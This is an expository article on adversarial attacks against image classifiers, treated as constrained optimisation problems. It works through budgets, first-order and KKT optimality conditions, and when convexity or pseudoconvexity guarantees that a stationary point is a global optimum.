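# Adversarial examples as constrained optimisation: first-order optimality conditions and when they identify the global optimum

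## What optimisation problem does an attacker solve?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a typical case, in which an image classifier labels a photograph of a pig "airliner" after noise too faint to see is added. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. The attacker finds the right noise by solving an optimisation problem. How well the attacker solves it also matters to the defender, because an attack that stops short of the worst perturbation makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

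### The classifier and its loss

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns one of k labels. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, n is 784 and each number is a brightness between 0 and 1. A neural network first computes k scores Z₁(x), …, Z_k(x), also known as logits, and the label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1,

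F_i(x) = exp(Z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(Z_j(x)),

and one treats F_i(x) as the probability that x belongs to class i.

The loss L measures how badly the classifier does on an input x whose true label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log F_y(x), which is close to 0 when the classifier assigns the true class a probability close to 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls to 0. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of inputs, whereas an attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

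The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L(x), has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker who knows the parameters can compute ∇L(x) by backpropagation, which training uses to compute the gradient with respect to the parameters. The attacker adds a perturbation vector δ to x, so the attacked input is x + δ.

### The largest loss within a budget

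Without a limit on δ the attacker could replace the pig with a real airliner. The standard problem therefore sets a budget ε:

maximise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p) is the ℓp norm, which measures the perturbation's size. The common choices of p are 1, 2 and ∞. For example, suppose an image has three pixels and the perturbation is δ = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2). Its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.5. Its ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length, is √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3. Its ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change, is 0.2. This δ is therefore within a budget of 0.3 under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but exceeds it under ℓ1.

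The perturbations within budget form a ball around the origin, and its shape depends on the norm. With three pixels, the ℓ2 ball is round. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and at its corners every pixel changes by the full ε. The ℓ1 ball is an octahedron, and at each corner the whole budget goes to a single pixel. Budgets in different norms are hard to compare because the gap between the norms can widen with the number of pixels. For example, changing all 784 pixels of a digit by ε gives an ℓ∞ norm of ε, an ℓ2 norm of 28ε and an ℓ1 norm of 784ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use ℓ2, ℓ∞ and a count of changed pixels, but acknowledge that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity.

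An image also has to remain an image. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, accordingly add the constraint that every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. The feasible set C consists of all δ that meet both constraints. Most of the optimisation literature minimises, so it helps to set f(δ) = −L(x + δ) and write the problem as

minimise f(δ) over δ in C.

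Both problems have the same solutions, and the minimum of f is minus the maximum loss. In this form, the attack is an instance of the much-studied problem of minimising a smooth function over a convex, closed and bounded set. *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro, 2021) lists the attack as an example of this problem, alongside traffic assignment and sparse regression.

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Tibshirani, in *Convexity II*, contrasts a hexagon, which passes this test, with a kidney shape, where a segment can leave the set and come back. Norm balls pass because of the triangle inequality: if u and v both have norm at most ε and θ lies between 0 and 1, then

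‖θu + (1 − θ)v‖ ≤ θ‖u‖ + (1 − θ)‖v‖ ≤ ε.

The pixel constraint defines a box, which is also convex, and the intersection of two convex sets is convex. A limit on the number of changed pixels generally does not define a convex set. For example, the perturbations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each change one pixel, but their midpoint changes two. This is one reason for using the ℓ1 norm as a convex substitute.

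A worst perturbation always exists under these constraints, because a continuous function on a non-empty, closed and bounded set attains its maximum (the extreme value theorem). The set C is non-empty because it contains δ = 0, closed because its constraints use ≤ rather than <, and bounded by the budget. The loss is continuous because the network is a chain of continuous operations. If any of these conditions fails, a maximum may not exist. For example, if the constraint on a single pixel were |δ| < ε and the loss rose steadily with δ, the attacker could always increase the loss by moving δ closer to ε. The theorem does not show how many worst perturbations there are or how to find one.

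The cross-entropy loss does not always determine whether the worst perturbation changes the label. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 means that the true class has probability below one tenth, so some other class must have a higher score. Below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability and therefore the highest score. Between these values, either outcome is possible. Attackers can instead use the margin, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class, which is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score.

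### The smallest perturbation, and the penalised form

One can turn the question round and ask how small a perturbation can be and still change the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to x + δ having the label t, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed this minimum-distance problem for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using the ℓ2 norm. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, the constraint becomes that the margin is at least zero, and Liang and colleagues call the minimum distance the input's robustness radius. When the loss is the margin, knowing the radius also answers the first question for every budget ε, because the largest margin within that budget is at least zero exactly when ε is at least the radius.

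The network makes both problems difficult, but it appears in a different place in each. In the maximum-loss problem, it is in the objective and the constraint is simple. In the minimum-distance problem, the objective is a norm, which is convex, and the network is in the constraint, so the feasible region is the set of inputs with label t, which can have almost any shape.

The penalised form moves the network back into the objective and drops the hard constraint:

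minimise ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ), with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The function g measures how far the attack is from success, and the weight c > 0 sets the trade-off between success and perturbation size. A solution to this problem may leave the label unchanged, so the attacker has to try several values of c and check each result. Carlini and Wagner chose c by a modified binary search. They also compared seven candidates for g and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the most common suggestion until then, performed worst.

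Sources disagree about whether the three forms are interchangeable. Chan (2020), in *Adversarial Attack*, states that with suitably tuned parameters all three give the same optimal value, and Carlini and Wagner hold that some c makes the penalised solution match the constrained one. Szegedy and colleagues claim exactness only for convex losses, which is the safer statement, as an example shows. Let g be the highest rival score minus the score of the target t, and suppose that the lowest attainable g is 1 with no perturbation, 0 at size 2 (the first success) and −5 at size 3. The penalised objective, size plus c times g, is then c at size 0, 2 at size 2 and 3 − 5c at size 3. If c is below 2, size 0 gives a lower value than size 2. If c is 2 or more, size 3 gives at most −7, which is also lower. So no c makes the smallest successful perturbation optimal.

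The g that Carlini and Wagner found most effective replaces negative values with zero. In the example, the perturbation of size 2 then has a lower objective value than both alternatives for any c above 2. This change does not fix every case. If g flattens out as it approaches zero, the last step towards success increases the perturbation's size by more than it reduces c times g, whatever the value of c.

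### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it output a particular label t. The maximum-loss problem covers both, with a different L for each. For an untargeted attack, L is the loss on the true label. For a targeted attack, L is minus the loss on t, so raising L makes t more probable.

A targeted goal is more demanding than an untargeted one, but it can give an easier optimisation problem. Chan points out that for a classifier with linear scores, the inputs assigned to the target class t form a convex set, because each other class adds one linear inequality. An untargeted attacker searches the inputs outside the true class's convex set, and that region is generally not convex. The attacker can avoid this difficulty by solving one targeted problem for each wrong class and keeping the result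 closest to the original input. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate version of this procedure.

### How the formulation developed, 2013–2017

The constrained problem first appeared in security research, with malware as its main application. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied detectors that flag a file when a score g is positive, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper reposted in 2017. Their attacker minimises g subject to a maximum distance from the original file, taking gradient steps and projecting back whenever a step leaves the feasible region. The attacker seeks the lowest score within reach because a defender could catch a file that has only just crossed the decision boundary by shifting the threshold a little. Earlier work had dealt only with linear classifiers and others that split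 the input space into two parts, one of them convex. Biggio and colleagues went beyond these to support vector machines and neural networks, and warned that the descent could end in a local minimum where the file is still flagged.

Szegedy and colleagues followed in December 2013 with the minimum-distance problem, its penalised approximation and the name "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) went back to a fixed budget in the ℓ∞ norm and replaced the loss with its linear approximation at x. The resulting problem has an exact one-step solution, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a version that repeats a smaller step and clips the result to the budget each time.

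Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) then described these methods with one formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They treated each attack as an attempt to maximise the loss L(x + δ) over a set of allowed perturbations δ, and robust training as choosing parameters that make this maximum small on average. They also recognised that the repeated step is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard constrained optimisation method, applied to the negative loss.

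### A convex set and a non-convex objective

A feasible point is a local minimum of f if no feasible point within some small distance of it has a lower value, and a global minimum if no point anywhere in C does. For convex functions the distinction disappears. A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points,

f(θu + (1 − θ)v) ≤ θf(u) + (1 − θ)f(v) for every θ between 0 and 1,

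and concave if −f is convex. eCampusOntario's *Local and Global Optima in Convex Optimization* gives the short proof. Let δ* be a local minimum and v any other feasible point, and move a fraction θ of the way from δ* towards v. By convexity f changes by at most θ(f(v) − f(δ*)). For small θ the change cannot be negative, because δ* is a local minimum, so f(v) is at least f(δ*).

The attacker's set C is convex, but the attacker's f usually is not. Even in logistic regression, the loss is L = log(1 + exp(m)), where the margin m is a linear function of δ plus a constant, so L is convex and f = −L is concave rather than convex. The attacker can still solve this case by maximising m directly, because the loss rises whenever m does. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their one-step attack is then exact.

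For a neural network, a perturbation can meet the first-order condition, which requires that no feasible direction improve the objective to first order, without being the worst case. This can happen even with one pixel. Suppose the margin is built from two ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise: m(δ) = −0.15 + max(0, δ) + 2·max(0, −δ), with |δ| ≤ 0.1. An attacker who starts slightly to the right of zero follows the gradient up to δ = 0.1, where the margin is −0.05 and the label has not changed. At δ = −0.1, the margin is +0.05 and the attack succeeds. Both ends of the interval are local maxima of the margin and meet the first-order condition, but only the left end is the global maximum. Boyd and Vandenberghe warn in *Convex Optimization* that local methods provide no information about how far such a stopping point is from optimal.

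## What must hold at a minimum over a convex set?

An unconstrained differentiable function can have a minimum only where its gradient is zero, but a constrained minimum can also occur where the gradient is nonzero. In the one-pixel example above, f is still falling at rate 1 when δ reaches 0.1, but δ = 0.1 is a local minimum because the budget stops the attacker from going further. A condition for a constrained minimum therefore has to combine the gradient with the directions the constraints allow.

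The set C is non-empty, closed and convex, and f has a continuous gradient. As is standard in optimisation, x denotes the variable we choose, so x, x* and y are points of C. In an attack, these points are perturbations, not images.

A small example shows what each form of the condition looks like in numbers. Minimise

f(x) = (x₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − 0.5)²

over the unit square, where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1. Since f is the squared distance from (2, 0.5), which lies to the right of the square, the solution is the nearest point of the square, x* = (1, 0.5). The gradient there is (−2, 0). The corner (1, 0) is a useful comparison, because it also lies on the right edge but is not a minimum. Its gradient is (−2, −1), and f is 1.25 there against 1 at x*.

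### Feasible directions

A direction p is feasible at x if x + tp lies in C for all sufficiently small t > 0. Grasmair (2019), in *Optimisation with Convex Constraints*, requires only that x + tp lie in C for some t > 0. The two definitions are equivalent when C is convex, because C then contains the whole segment from x to x + tp, but they can differ when C is not convex.

Convexity also gives a simple description of all the feasible directions. If y is any point of C, then y − x is feasible at x, because

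x + t(y − x) = (1 − t)x + ty

lies on the segment between x and y for every t from 0 to 1. Conversely, if p is feasible, then y = x + tp lies in C for some t > 0, and p = (y − x)/t. The feasible directions at x are therefore exactly the positive multiples of y − x, with y running over C. One can check every direction by checking every point.

At an interior point, where a small ball around x fits inside C, every direction is feasible. At a boundary point, some directions are not. From (1, 0.5) one can move in any direction with p₁ ≤ 0, and from the corner (1, 0) one also needs p₂ ≥ 0. Andréasson, Evgrafov and Patriksson (2005), in *An Introduction to Optimization*, give the general rule for linear constraints a·x ≤ b. A feasible direction p must satisfy a·p ≤ 0 for every active constraint, meaning one that holds with equality at x, and the other constraints do not restrict p.

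### The first-order condition and its proof

The inner product u·v = Σ uᵢvᵢ is positive when u and v make an acute angle, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when the angle is obtuse. The necessary condition is as follows. If x* is a local minimum of f over C, then

∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in C.

To prove it, take any y in C and walk from x* towards it. The point x* + t(y − x*) is in C for every t between 0 and 1, and for small t it is close enough to x* that f cannot be lower there. Dividing the difference by t > 0 gives

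[f(x* + t(y − x*)) − f(x*)] / t ≥ 0.

As t falls to 0, this quotient tends to the directional derivative ∇f(x*)·(y − x*). A limit of non-negative numbers is non-negative, which proves the claim.

Andréasson and colleagues call the condition a variational inequality and any point of C that satisfies it a stationary point. The proof requires C to be convex, but not f, so the result applies to a neural network wherever its loss is differentiable. A global minimum is also a local one, so the worst perturbation must also satisfy the condition.

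In the example, ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) = −2(y₁ − 1) = 2(1 − y₁), which is never negative because y₁ ≤ 1. The corner (1, 0) fails the condition because, with y = (1, 1), the inner product is (−2)(0) + (−1)(1) = −1, so f decreases up the edge from that corner.

If x* is an interior point of C, the condition reduces to ∇f(x*) = 0. For small t > 0, the point y = x* − t∇f(x*) lies in C, and substituting it into the condition gives −t‖∇f(x*)‖² ≥ 0 (with the Euclidean norm), which holds only if the gradient is zero. So a perturbation that is strictly within budget and leaves every pixel strictly between 0 and 1 can be stationary only where the loss gradient is zero.

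The condition is not sufficient for a global minimum, as the one-pixel example showed, and a stationary point need not even be a local minimum. Farina (2025) suggests −x² and x³ as test cases in *First-order optimality conditions*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On the interval from −1 to 1, both functions have zero gradient at x = 0, which is the maximum of −x² but neither a maximum nor a minimum of x³. If f is convex, the condition is sufficient for a global minimum.

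The inequality can fail at a local minimum if C is not convex, as MIT's *Optimization over a Convex Set; Optimality Conditions* illustrates. A limit on the number of changed pixels gives a concrete case. Suppose an attacker may change one of two pixels, by at most 1, and the loss is δ₁ + 2δ₂, so the attacker minimises f = −δ₁ − 2δ₂. From (1, 0), the only small change allowed is to reduce δ₁, which raises f, so (1, 0) is a local minimum. But y = (0, 1) is also allowed, and it gives an inner product of (−1)(−1) + (−2)(1) = −1, which violates the inequality. The proof fails at its first step because it moves along the segment between the two points, where both pixels are changed.

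### The normal cone

Multiplying the inequality by −1 turns it into a statement about where −∇f(x*) points. The normal cone of C at x is the set

N(x) = {v : v·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y in C},

which contains the vectors that make no acute angle with any feasible direction. It is a cone because any positive multiple of a member is also a member. The first-order condition holds exactly when

−∇f(x*) lies in N(x*).

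The condition requires −∇f, the direction of steepest descent, to point away from the set. An attack minimises f = −L, so −∇f is the gradient of the loss L, and a perturbation is stationary when this gradient lies in the normal cone.

We can find the cone at (1, 0.5) from the definition. Setting y = (1, 1) and y = (1, 0) gives 0.5v₂ ≤ 0 and −0.5v₂ ≤ 0, so v₂ = 0. Setting y = (0, 0.5) gives −v₁ ≤ 0. This leaves only the vectors (s, 0) with s ≥ 0, all of which are in the cone, including −∇f(x*) = (2, 0). At the corner (1, 0), the cone is the quarter-plane of vectors (s, −t) with s and t non-negative, and −∇f = (2, 1) lies outside it because its second entry is positive.

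The cone is larger where the boundary is sharper. For the square, it is just the zero vector at an interior point, a ray on an edge and a quarter-plane at a corner. A corner is therefore stationary for a wide range of gradients, whereas an interior point is stationary only if the gradient is zero.

### The linearised objective

The condition can also be read as an optimisation problem of its own. Near x*, the first-order approximation of f is

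f(x*) + ∇f(x*)·(y − x*).

The inequality requires this approximation to be at least f(x*) throughout C, and at y = x* it equals f(x*). So x* is stationary exactly when it minimises the linear function ∇f(x*)·y over C, or equivalently when

the minimum of ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) over y in C is 0.

This replaces infinitely many inequalities with one minimisation, which is a linear programme if linear constraints define C. If the minimum at a point x is negative, any y that attains it gives a feasible direction y − x along which f decreases. Andréasson and colleagues point out that descent algorithms, including the Frank–Wolfe method, follow directly from this.

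In the example, the linear function at x* is −2y₁. Its minimum over the square is −2, which it takes at x* and at every other point on the right edge. Solving the linearised problem at a solution may therefore return a different point, so a test for stationarity should compare values of the linear function rather than points. At the corner (1, 0), the linear function is −2y₁ − y₂. Its value there is −2, but its minimum over the square is −3, at (1, 1), so the corner is not stationary.

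### The projection that leaves a stationary point where it is

The Euclidean projection P(z) is the point of C closest to z in the ℓ2 norm. For the unit square, it replaces any coordinate above 1 with 1 and any coordinate below 0 with 0. The last geometric form of the condition is

x* = P(x* − α∇f(x*)) for any α > 0.

If one takes a step downhill from a stationary point and projects the result back onto C, one arrives where one started.

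To derive this, one first needs a test for whether a point q of C is the projection of z. If q is the closest point, it minimises ½‖x − z‖² over C, and since the gradient of this function at q is q − z, the necessary condition gives

(q − z)·(y − q) ≥ 0 for every y in C.

The converse follows by expanding the square:

‖y − z‖² = ‖q − z‖² + 2(q − z)·(y − q) + ‖y − q‖².

If the middle term is never negative, every other y in C is strictly further from z than q is, so q is the unique projection of z onto C. Setting z = x* − α∇f(x*) and q = x* gives q − z = α∇f(x*), so the test becomes α∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in C. Dividing by α gives the first-order condition.

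Because α cancels, a downhill step followed by projection leaves a stationary point unchanged and moves any other point, for any positive step size α. From x* = (1, 0.5), the downhill step leads to (1 + 2α, 0.5), and the projection resets the first coordinate to 1. From the corner (1, 0), the step leads to (1 + 2α, α), which projects to (1, α) when α is at most 1, so the point moves up the edge.

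A step can move the point without lowering f. With α = 1, the corner (1, 0) goes to (1, 1), where f is again 1.25, and the next step leads back to (1, 0). The iteration alternates between the two corners and never reaches the solution midway between them. Any α strictly between 0 and 1 would have lowered f on the first step. Grasmair notes that repeating the step and projection converges if α is small enough and f is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

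### Multipliers and the KKT conditions

The forms so far treat C as a shape. In practice one usually has a list of constraints, gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for inequalities and hᵢ(x) = 0 for equalities, and wants a condition in terms of their gradients. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions provide one. They require a feasible x* and numbers λⱼ and μᵢ, known as multipliers, such that

−∇f(x*) = Σⱼ λⱼ∇gⱼ(x*) + Σᵢ μᵢ∇hᵢ(x*),

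λⱼ ≥ 0 for every j, and

λⱼgⱼ(x*) = 0 for every j.

The last line, complementary slackness, means that a constraint can have a positive multiplier only if it is active. −∇f is like a force that pulls a ball towards lower values of f, and the constraints are like walls. When the ball is at rest, the walls it touches push back and cancel the pull. Walls can only push, so λⱼ is non-negative, and a wall that the ball does not touch exerts no force.

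Kuhn and Tucker published the result in 1951. Karush had obtained it in his master's thesis at the University of Chicago in 1939, as Cottle (2012) recounts, and his name was later added to theirs.

The conditions are easiest to derive when the only constraints are xᵢ ≥ 0. Davenport and Romberg (2026), in *Optimality conditions for constrained optimization*, derive them by substituting particular points y into the variational inequality. Setting y = 0 gives −∇f(x*)·x* ≥ 0 and setting y = 2x* gives ∇f(x*)·x* ≥ 0, so ∇f(x*)·x* = 0. The inequality then reduces to ∇f(x*)·y ≥ 0 for every y ≥ 0, so every entry of the gradient is non-negative. Since ∇f(x*)·x* is a sum of non-negative products and equals zero, each product must be zero, so the i-th entry of the gradient is zero wherever x*ᵢ is positive. The multipliers are the entries of the gradient. Davenport and Romberg assume that f is convex,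 but this half of their argument does not use convexity.

For general linear inequalities aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ, the derivation uses Farkas' lemma, which implies that exactly one of two things is true. Either −∇f(x*) is a sum of non-negative multiples of the active aⱼ, or there is a direction p with ∇f(x*)·p < 0 and aⱼ·p ≤ 0 for every active constraint. Such a p would be a feasible direction along which f falls, and the first-order condition rules that out at a minimum, so the first case holds and the coefficients in the sum are the multipliers. The active aⱼ generate the normal cone at x*.

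The constraints for the unit square are x₁ − 1 ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ − 1 ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0. At x* = (1, 0.5) only the first is active, and its gradient is (1, 0). Since −∇f(x*) = (2, 0) = 2·(1, 0), the KKT conditions hold with multiplier 2 on the first constraint and 0 on the others. At the corner (1, 0), the constraint −x₂ ≤ 0 is also active, with gradient (0, −1). There −∇f(1, 0) = (2, 1) = 2·(1, 0) − 1·(0, −1), so the KKT conditions fail because the multiplier on −x₂ ≤ 0 is negative. The negative multiplier means that f decreases as x moves up from the bottom edge.

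The size of a multiplier can also show how fast the optimal value changes as its constraint is relaxed. Relaxing x₁ ≤ 1 to x₁ ≤ 1 + s changes the smallest value of f to (1 − s)² = 1 − 2s + s², which initially falls at rate 2, the value of the multiplier. When the worst perturbation varies smoothly with the budget, the multiplier on ‖δ‖ − ε ≤ 0 is the rate at which the largest loss rises with ε.

The multiplier of an equality constraint can have either sign, because one can move along the constraint in both directions. For example, suppose an attacker's only constraint is to keep the total brightness of the image unchanged, so that Σδᵢ = 0. The KKT conditions require all entries of the loss gradient to be equal. If two entries differed, the attacker could raise the loss by brightening the pixel with the larger entry and darkening the other by the same amount.

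### Why the KKT conditions need a constraint qualification

The variational inequality holds at every local minimum over a convex set, but the KKT conditions can fail at one because they depend on how the constraints are written. Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, gives the example of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0. The only feasible point is 0, so it is the minimum. But the derivative of x² at 0 is 0, and no λ satisfies −1 = λ·0. The variational inequality still holds, since the only y to test is 0 itself, and so does the normal cone condition, since the normal cone is the whole line, which contains −1. If the same set is written as x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, multipliers exist (0 and 1, for instance).

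The KKT conditions use only the linear approximation of each constraint at x*. For x² ≤ 0, that approximation is 0 ≤ 0, which excludes nothing. A constraint qualification is an extra assumption that prevents this loss of information. Linear constraints don't need one because they are their own linear approximations.

For convex constraint functions the standard choice is Slater's condition, which the University of Toronto's *Optimization with inequality constraints* traces to a 1950 paper. It requires a point x̂ at which every inequality is strict, gⱼ(x̂) < 0. Grasmair proves that the KKT conditions then hold at every local minimum, whether or not f is convex. The point x̂ helps because a convex function never falls below its linear approximation. For an active constraint, gⱼ(x*) = 0, so

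∇gⱼ(x*)·(x̂ − x*) ≤ gⱼ(x̂) < 0.

The direction x̂ − x* therefore points strictly inside every active constraint. Let p be any direction that the linear approximations allow, so that ∇gⱼ(x*)·p ≤ 0 for each active j. Adding a small positive multiple of x̂ − x* to p makes each of these inequalities strict, so the new direction is feasible. As the multiple shrinks to 0, these feasible directions converge to p. The first-order condition holds along each of them, so it also holds along p, because ∇f(x*)·p is continuous in p. So f cannot fall to first order along any direction that the linear approximations allow, and Farkas' lemma gives the multipliers as before.

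If the constraint functions are not convex, a strictly feasible point does not guarantee that the KKT conditions hold at a minimum. Farina gives the example of minimising −x subject to y ≤ (1 − x)³, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The point (0.5, 0.05) satisfies all three constraints strictly. The solution is (1, 0), where the feasible region narrows to a sharp tip. The active constraints there have gradients (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no combination of them gives −∇f = (1, 0). Linearising these constraints at the tip leaves only y = 0, which does not stop x from exceeding 1. Kuhn and Tucker introduced their own constraint qualification to exclude this kind of outward-pointing cusp.

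In the attacker's maximum-loss problem, linear inequalities describe both the budget and the pixel limits under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, so no constraint qualification is needed. Under the ℓ2 norm, the budget can be written as ‖δ‖² − ε² ≤ 0, which δ = 0 satisfies strictly whenever ε is positive. Slater's condition then holds even if a black or white pixel makes a pixel limit active at δ = 0, because, as Grasmair notes, the condition does not require linear constraints to hold strictly. It fails only when the budget is zero, as in the x² ≤ 0 example.

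In the minimum-distance problem the network is in the constraint, so Slater's condition is generally unavailable. Another qualification that Farina lists still applies without any convexity: the gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, which for a single constraint means that its gradient is not zero. Suppose an attacker minimises ½‖δ‖² in the ℓ2 norm subject to a margin m of at least zero, with no pixel limits active at the solution. If the margin is smooth there and its gradient is not zero, the KKT conditions give

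δ* = λ∇m(x + δ*), with λ ≥ 0,

where x is again the original image. The smallest successful perturbation therefore points along the margin's gradient at the attacked image, and it meets the decision boundary at a right angle.

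## When does the first-order condition identify a global minimum?

Every worst-case perturbation satisfies the first-order condition, but other perturbations can satisfy it too. Farina describes this kind of test as giving false positives but never false negatives. If f is convex, only worst-case perturbations satisfy the condition.

### The characterisation for convex functions

Let f be convex and differentiable on a convex set C, and let x* be a point of C. Then x* is a global minimum of f over C if and only if

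∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in C.

The proof in the previous section shows that every minimum meets the condition, and it does not use the convexity of f. The converse does, through the gradient inequality:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y in C.

This means that a convex function never falls below its linear approximation at any point. Farina (2025), in *The special case of convex functions*, derives it from the definition of convexity, which gives

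f(x + t(y − x)) ≤ f(x) + t(f(y) − f(x)) for every t between 0 and 1.

Subtracting f(x) and dividing by t > 0 gives

[f(x + t(y − x)) − f(x)] / t ≤ f(y) − f(x).

As t falls to 0, the left side tends to ∇f(x)·(y − x), which proves the inequality. At x = x*, the first-order condition makes this inner product non-negative for every y in C, so f(y) ≥ f(x*) and x* is a global minimum.

The function in the unit-square example, f(x) = (x₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − 0.5)², is convex, so its value and gradient at x* = (1, 0.5) are enough to show that x* is a global minimum over the square. The value is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). The gradient inequality then gives f(y) ≥ 1 + 2(1 − y₁) ≥ 1 for every y in the square, because y₁ ≤ 1.

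KKT multipliers also prove global optimality when f and the constraint functions gⱼ are convex and any equality constraints are linear. Davenport and Romberg show this for one inequality constraint, and the same argument works for several. If gⱼ is active at x* and y is feasible, the gradient inequality for gⱼ gives

∇gⱼ(x*)·(y − x*) ≤ gⱼ(y) − gⱼ(x*) ≤ 0.

−∇f(x*) is a sum of non-negative multiples of these gradients, plus equality terms that contribute nothing, so ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0. This implication needs no constraint qualification, because the multipliers are already known.

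To apply the theorem, we must know that f is convex. A twice-differentiable function on an open convex set is convex exactly when pᵀ∇²f(x)p ≥ 0 for every point x and direction p, where the Hessian ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. Farina also lists operations that preserve convexity, such as adding convex functions or taking their maximum. Ahmadi (2018) cites a proof that checking convexity is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree four. An attacker minimises f = −L, so the theorem requires the loss L to be concave in the perturbation.

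*First-Order Analysis of Optimization in Uniformly Convex Metric Spaces* (2026) proves the same characterisation with shortest paths in place of straight line segments and directional derivatives in place of gradients.

### Local minima and uniqueness

The theorem gives a second proof that every local minimum of a convex f over C is global, since every local minimum meets the first-order condition.

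A convex problem can have many global minima. For example, every point on the right edge of the unit square minimises the convex function −2x₁ over the square. The minimisers always form a convex set, because if f equals its minimum value f* at two points, convexity prevents it from exceeding f* on the line segment between them.

A function is strictly convex if its graph lies strictly below the chord between any two distinct points, except at the ends. Such a function has at most one minimiser. If x and y were two different minimisers, their midpoint would be in C and would satisfy

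f(½x + ½y) < ½f(x) + ½f(y) = f*,

which is impossible. Strict convexity does not guarantee that a minimiser exists, but the extreme value theorem does so for the attacker's closed and bounded C.

Strong convexity also shows how far a nearly optimal point can be from the minimiser. It adds a quadratic term to the gradient inequality:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖₂², with μ > 0.

Setting x = x* and using the first-order condition gives f(y) − f* ≥ (μ/2)‖y − x*‖₂². In the unit-square example μ is 2, so a point whose value is within 0.01 of the minimum lies within 0.1 of (1, 0.5). No such bound holds for −2x₁, whose minimisers can be a distance of 1 apart.

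### A bound on the distance from the minimum

An algorithm usually stops near a stationary point rather than exactly at one. For convex f, one can bound how far its value is from f* without knowing f*:

f(x) − f* ≤ max over y in C of ∇f(x)·(x − y).

The right side is the Frank–Wolfe gap, which also serves as a measure of how close an attack is to stationarity. Pokutta (2023), in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, proves the bound in two steps. The gradient inequality from x to a minimiser x* rearranges to

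f(x) − f* ≤ ∇f(x)·(x − x*).

We do not know x*, but it is in C, so the maximum over all y in C is at least as large as the value at y = x*. We compute this maximum, the gap, by solving the linearised problem from the previous section, so it is zero at stationary points and positive everywhere else. The sufficiency theorem is therefore the special case in which the gap is zero.

At the corner (1, 0) of the unit square, the linear function is −2 and its minimum is −3, so the gap is 1, while f is 0.25 above its minimum. Close to the solution, the gap can exceed the true difference by a larger factor. At (1, 0.4), the gap is 0.12 but f is only 0.01 above its minimum. A small gap guarantees that f is close to its minimum, but f can also be close to its minimum when the gap is larger.

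### Pseudoconvex functions

The sufficiency proof uses convexity only to conclude that f(y) ≥ f(x*) when the inner product is non-negative. Mangasarian (1965), in *Pseudo-Convex Functions*, turns this implication into a definition. A differentiable function f is pseudoconvex on C if, for all x and y in C,

∇f(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 implies f(y) ≥ f(x).

Every stationary point of a pseudoconvex function over a convex C is therefore a global minimum. Convex functions are pseudoconvex by the gradient inequality, but some pseudoconvex functions are not convex. Mangasarian's example is x + x³, which curves downwards for negative x. Its derivative 1 + 3x² is always positive, so on the interval from −1 to 1 the only stationary point is the minimum at −1.

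By contrast, x³ is not pseudoconvex, because its derivative is zero at 0, which is not a minimum. According to *Characterizations of Pseudoconvex Functions* (2018), a pseudoconvex function on an interval decreases, then stays constant, then increases, although one or two of these stages may be missing, and its derivative is zero only at global minima. The function x³ is increasing, so it has the right shape and fails only the condition on the derivative.

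A function f is quasiconvex if, for every number α, the set of points with f(x) ≤ α is convex. Quasiconvexity alone does not make the first-order condition sufficient for a global minimum. *Optimality conditions with cone-generalized convex vector functions* (2014) reports the missing condition, which Crouzeix and Ferland identified. They showed that a differentiable quasiconvex function is pseudoconvex exactly when every point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

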